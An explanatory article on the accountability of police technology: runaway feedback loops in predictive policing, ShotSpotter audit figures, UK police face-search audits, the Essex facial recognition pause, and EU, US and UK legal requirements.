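The bias grows if the software also uses the log to choose where to send people next. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, and each police patrol finds and records one crime a day wherever it goes. Past patrols favoured A, so the records show 60 crimes there and 40 in B. Each morning the software sends eight patrols to the district with more recorded crime and two to the other.

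| Days | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 300 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 860 | 240 | 3.6 |

After 100 days the records suggest that A has nearly four times as much crime as B, even though every entry is accurate. Splitting the patrols in proportion to the records would keep the mistake from growing but would not correct it. On average, A would get six patrols a day and B four, and the ratio of A's recorded crime to B's would stay at 1.5.

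Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this problem as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball to choose a district, and if they find a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. If two districts have equal crime, the split of patrols between them can settle almost anywhere, depending on chance in the early draws. If one has slightly more crime, it eventually receives nearly all the patrols. Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because they don't depend on where officers are, but they don't remove it.

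Their remedy is to count finds less often from places where patrols go more often. In the example, 80% of patrols go to A and 20% to B, so the software would keep each find from A with 20% probability and each find from B with 80% probability. On average, that leaves 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 finds a day from A and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 from B, which matches the equal crime in the two places.

This works if patrols in A and B are similar, but not if officers in A know which corner to watch on a Friday night while those in B drive around at random. Patrols in A would then find more crime even if A and B had the same amount.

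### Using a few random patrols as a check

The force can expose the error by choosing the district for one patrol in ten by coin toss, choosing the street and hour at random, and logging what those patrols find separately. Over 60 days, the random patrols would find about 30 crimes in each district. If A really had three times as much crime as B, as the day-30 records suggest, they would find about 45 in A and 15 in B, and the chance of an even split would be less than 1 in 10,000.

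Even when the records are right, the check only slightly reduces the number of crimes found. If crime in A is three times as high as in B, a patrol would find 1.5 crimes a day in A and 0.5 in B, so a random patrol would find one on average. Moving one of ten patrols from A to a random district would reduce the crimes the force finds by about 4%. The greater harm is to residents if officers use the random patrols to stop people without good reason, so officers on those patrols should need the ordinary grounds for a stop.

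### Gunshot detection

City auditors have examined years of real use of ShotSpotter, an alert system that places microphones around a neighbourhood. Its software picks out bangs that may be gunfire, and company reviewers listen to the recordings before alerting the police.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police found evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1% (10.9% excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome). The inspectors also found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of the reason for stopping or searching someone there. This is a separate feedback loop, in which unconfirmed alerts become grounds for more police contact. The city stopped using the system in September 2024.

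New York City's Comptroller published a similar audit in 2024. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm or rule out the other 771. Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm, or roughly half an hour on each.

The company, now called SoundThinking, replied that the auditors had misunderstood the product and that a lack of physical evidence does not mean nobody fired a gun. That is a fair point, since revolvers leave no casings behind and people who hear shots do not always talk to the police. The auditors count an alert as confirmed only if officers find something, so they can miss real gunfire. But the company's own figure of 97% accuracy can be too high, because it counts an alert as correct unless a customer reports an error.

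The share of alerts that were real shootings lies somewhere between 13% and 97%, which is too wide a range to decide a contract on. If police find evidence after 40% of real shootings, for example, the New York figure implies that about a third of alerts were real. A city could narrow the range by choosing a few alerts at random each week and searching those places thoroughly, with a dog trained to find casings and a visit to every nearby home. Firing blanks at known times and places would measure how often the system misses gunfire.

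A low share of confirmed shootings is also not enough to decide whether to keep using the alerts. New York spent about 3.5 hours on unconfirmed alerts for every shooting it confirmed. That time would be worthwhile if the alerts got officers to bleeding victims sooner, but not if someone also called emergency services within a minute of most of those shootings. Auditors should therefore compare arrival times and survival with and without the alerts.

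### Audits of police face searches

The inspectorate found in November 2026 that British police forces often lacked the management information to evaluate what their searches of the national custody database contributed to investigations, according to Biometric Update. Two forces each made more than 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. Without data on outcomes, nobody can tell whether the forces that search most are making unnecessary requests or those that search least are missing leads.

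LBC gives the results of the national audit requirement, under which each force has to examine 1% of its searches.

| Audit result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Examined the required number | 2 |
| Examined more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor with no access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 of the 43 forces could show that they met the requirement. The requirement is also weak for small forces. Suppose officers mishandle one search in 100. An auditor who checks 250 of a large force's 25,000 searches has a 92% chance of seeing at least one such case, but an auditor who checks 10 of a small force's 1,000 has about a 10% chance. Every force could instead check at least 200 searches, or all of them if it makes fewer than 200, along with every search that led to an arrest.

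Poor records can also harm the people who appear in the search results. Big Brother Watch points out that someone could become a suspect with no documented reason, which would make a wrongful arrest hard to challenge. The inspectors praised West Yorkshire Police's case-management software for these searches, so the problem can be solved. They want national requirements for management information by the end of 2027.

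The data protection regulator found the same weakness. ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports 107 recommendations from audits of five forces, including that forces keep clearer records of what personal information they use and where it comes from. Compliance was generally better for live cameras than for database searches. In a later audit of the Metropolitan Police, all three recommendations marked urgent concerned database searches, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. Live cameras attract more protest, but they are easier to supervise because police use them openly in one place for a few hours.

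### The Essex pause

Essex Police stopped using their live cameras on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. Jennings describes all four false alerts up to that date.

| Date | Watchlist image | Would the later limit on image size have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2024 | A thumbnail instead of the original picture | Probably |
| 18 August 2025 | A 1.9-kilobyte file | Probably |
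| 23 August 2025 | A 9-kilobyte file of "reasonable quality", with a score of 55.19 | Unclear |
| 26 August 2025 | A 216-kilobyte side view of a missing child, with a score of 75.46 | No |

After the Southend alert, the force had the software reconfigured to reject poor images and expected this to prevent a repeat. Ten months later, the software still accepted a 1.9-kilobyte file. Trying to load a bad image before each deployment would have revealed the fault in seconds.

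On its web page, the force attributes all four alerts to poor-quality images, but its review found one image reasonable and another far above the recommended size. A side view can be a poor basis for a match even in a sharp picture, so a rule about the angle of the face would have helped more in the last case than a rule about size. That alert was also the least harmful kind of mistake, since approaching a child who resembles a missing one does little harm compared with overlooking the right child.

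Accounts of why the force stopped differ. Jennings says that the pause followed the false alerts, but also lists it among the responses to the University of Cambridge's study. In that test of 188 actors, the software correctly identified about ten more in every 100 Black people than in every 100 White people. The force later cited only the study in public, while the supplier announced that the pause was for the regulator's audit. The supplier's explanation is wrong, because ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that Essex had paused before the audit began. The false alerts probably determined when the force paused, and the study made it hard to resume quickly.

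Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* (2026) reports that the public learned of the pause only when the regulator published its audit in March 2026. Until then, the force's list of deployments ended in August. The regulator said the force had to reduce the risks before using the cameras again.

Before restarting in April 2026, the force:

- raised the minimum size of a face, to 100 pixels wide for watchlist pictures and from 50 to 60 pixels for live ones
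- asked the supplier to reduce the difference between ethnic groups
- obtained the National Physical Laboratory's results and the scientific adviser's reading of both studies
- consulted its ethics committee and revised its procedures
- committed itself to reviewing alerts, interventions and outcomes every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity

This is a more thorough response than most forces have published, but it left two gaps. First, Cambridge ran its test in February 2025 and the laboratory began testing that May, so both studies seem to predate the supplier's changes. If so, the only evidence for the new version was the supplier's word. Second, the force took reassurance from its past deployments, which showed no disparity after an alert. Cambridge had found a difference in whom the software missed, and a wanted White man who walks past without an alert never appears in the outcome data.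 Essex Police also do not routinely record the ethnic make-up of their watchlists, so they cannot compare the share of each group that the cameras find.

The absence of false alerts since the restart also doesn't show that the changes worked. At the old rate of one false alert per 647,000 faces, there was about a 58% chance of seeing none in the 353,000 faces scanned since. The total false-alert rate would have been a poor trigger for the pause, because the laboratory's figure for a watchlist of 1,800 implies about 45 false alerts in the 2.59 million faces scanned before it, and there were only four. The force stopped because of a cluster of false alerts and an unexplained difference between groups, so a written case should include limits on both.

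### What the law requires

By December 2026 the European Union had enacted rules for police AI, the US government had rules for its own agencies, and Britain had announced a law but not yet put it before Parliament.

| Rules | Testing | Human oversight | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers show accuracy and robustness before sale and monitor the system afterwards | Two trained people separately confirm a face match before police act on it | Logs show the database searched, the matching images and who confirmed the match |
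| US memorandum M-25-21, high-impact AI | Agencies test before use and keep monitoring | Trained operators, a person able to intervene, and a way to appeal | A written impact assessment and a central record of exemptions |
| Planned UK law | Independent tests for bias by age, gender and race | An independent watchdog | Not yet specified |

The EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025, with narrow exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent imminent threats to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. A general list of people wanted by the courts, which Essex may use, would not qualify for an exception.

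The Act originally set the duties in the table to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. National law can also exempt police from the two-person rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A force has little reason to wait for the deadline, since having a second person check takes about a minute. The Act also requires an organisation to suspend a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and to inform the maker and the regulator. Software that dispatches emergency services counts as high-risk, which may include some search and gun-alert tools. Maps that forecast crime by place do not clearly fit any high-risk category.

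In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to meet its minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using any system that falls short. The rules apply when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety, even if a person makes the final decision. They seem to cover a face-matching app that immigration agents use in the street, but an agency could argue that a match is only one lead among several. Senior officials can also grant exemptions. The memorandum does not bind city police, who are subject to state and local laws such as Indiana's rule on line-ups.

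**The United Kingdom.** On 4 November 2026 the government announced safeguards and an independent watchdog for police facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Police would need grounds to believe that wanted people may be in an area before using live facial recognition cameras there. The government plans to put the rules in its Police Reform Bill. William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, has asked what the bill will contain, how it will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise (Biometric Update, *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*).

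Until the bill passes, police rely on general law, including data protection and equality duties. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy in April 2026, finding that the policy constrained officers enough. Officers had stopped one of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, and threatened him with arrest after the cameras misidentified him as his brother.

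Reports differ on how the watchdog would stop a force. Biometric Update describes a power to pause deployments, while IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) describes enforcement action that might lead to a court injunction. The difference matters if the court case is slow. Before its pause, Essex used its cameras about once every five days, so it could have deployed them about a dozen more times during two months of legal argument.
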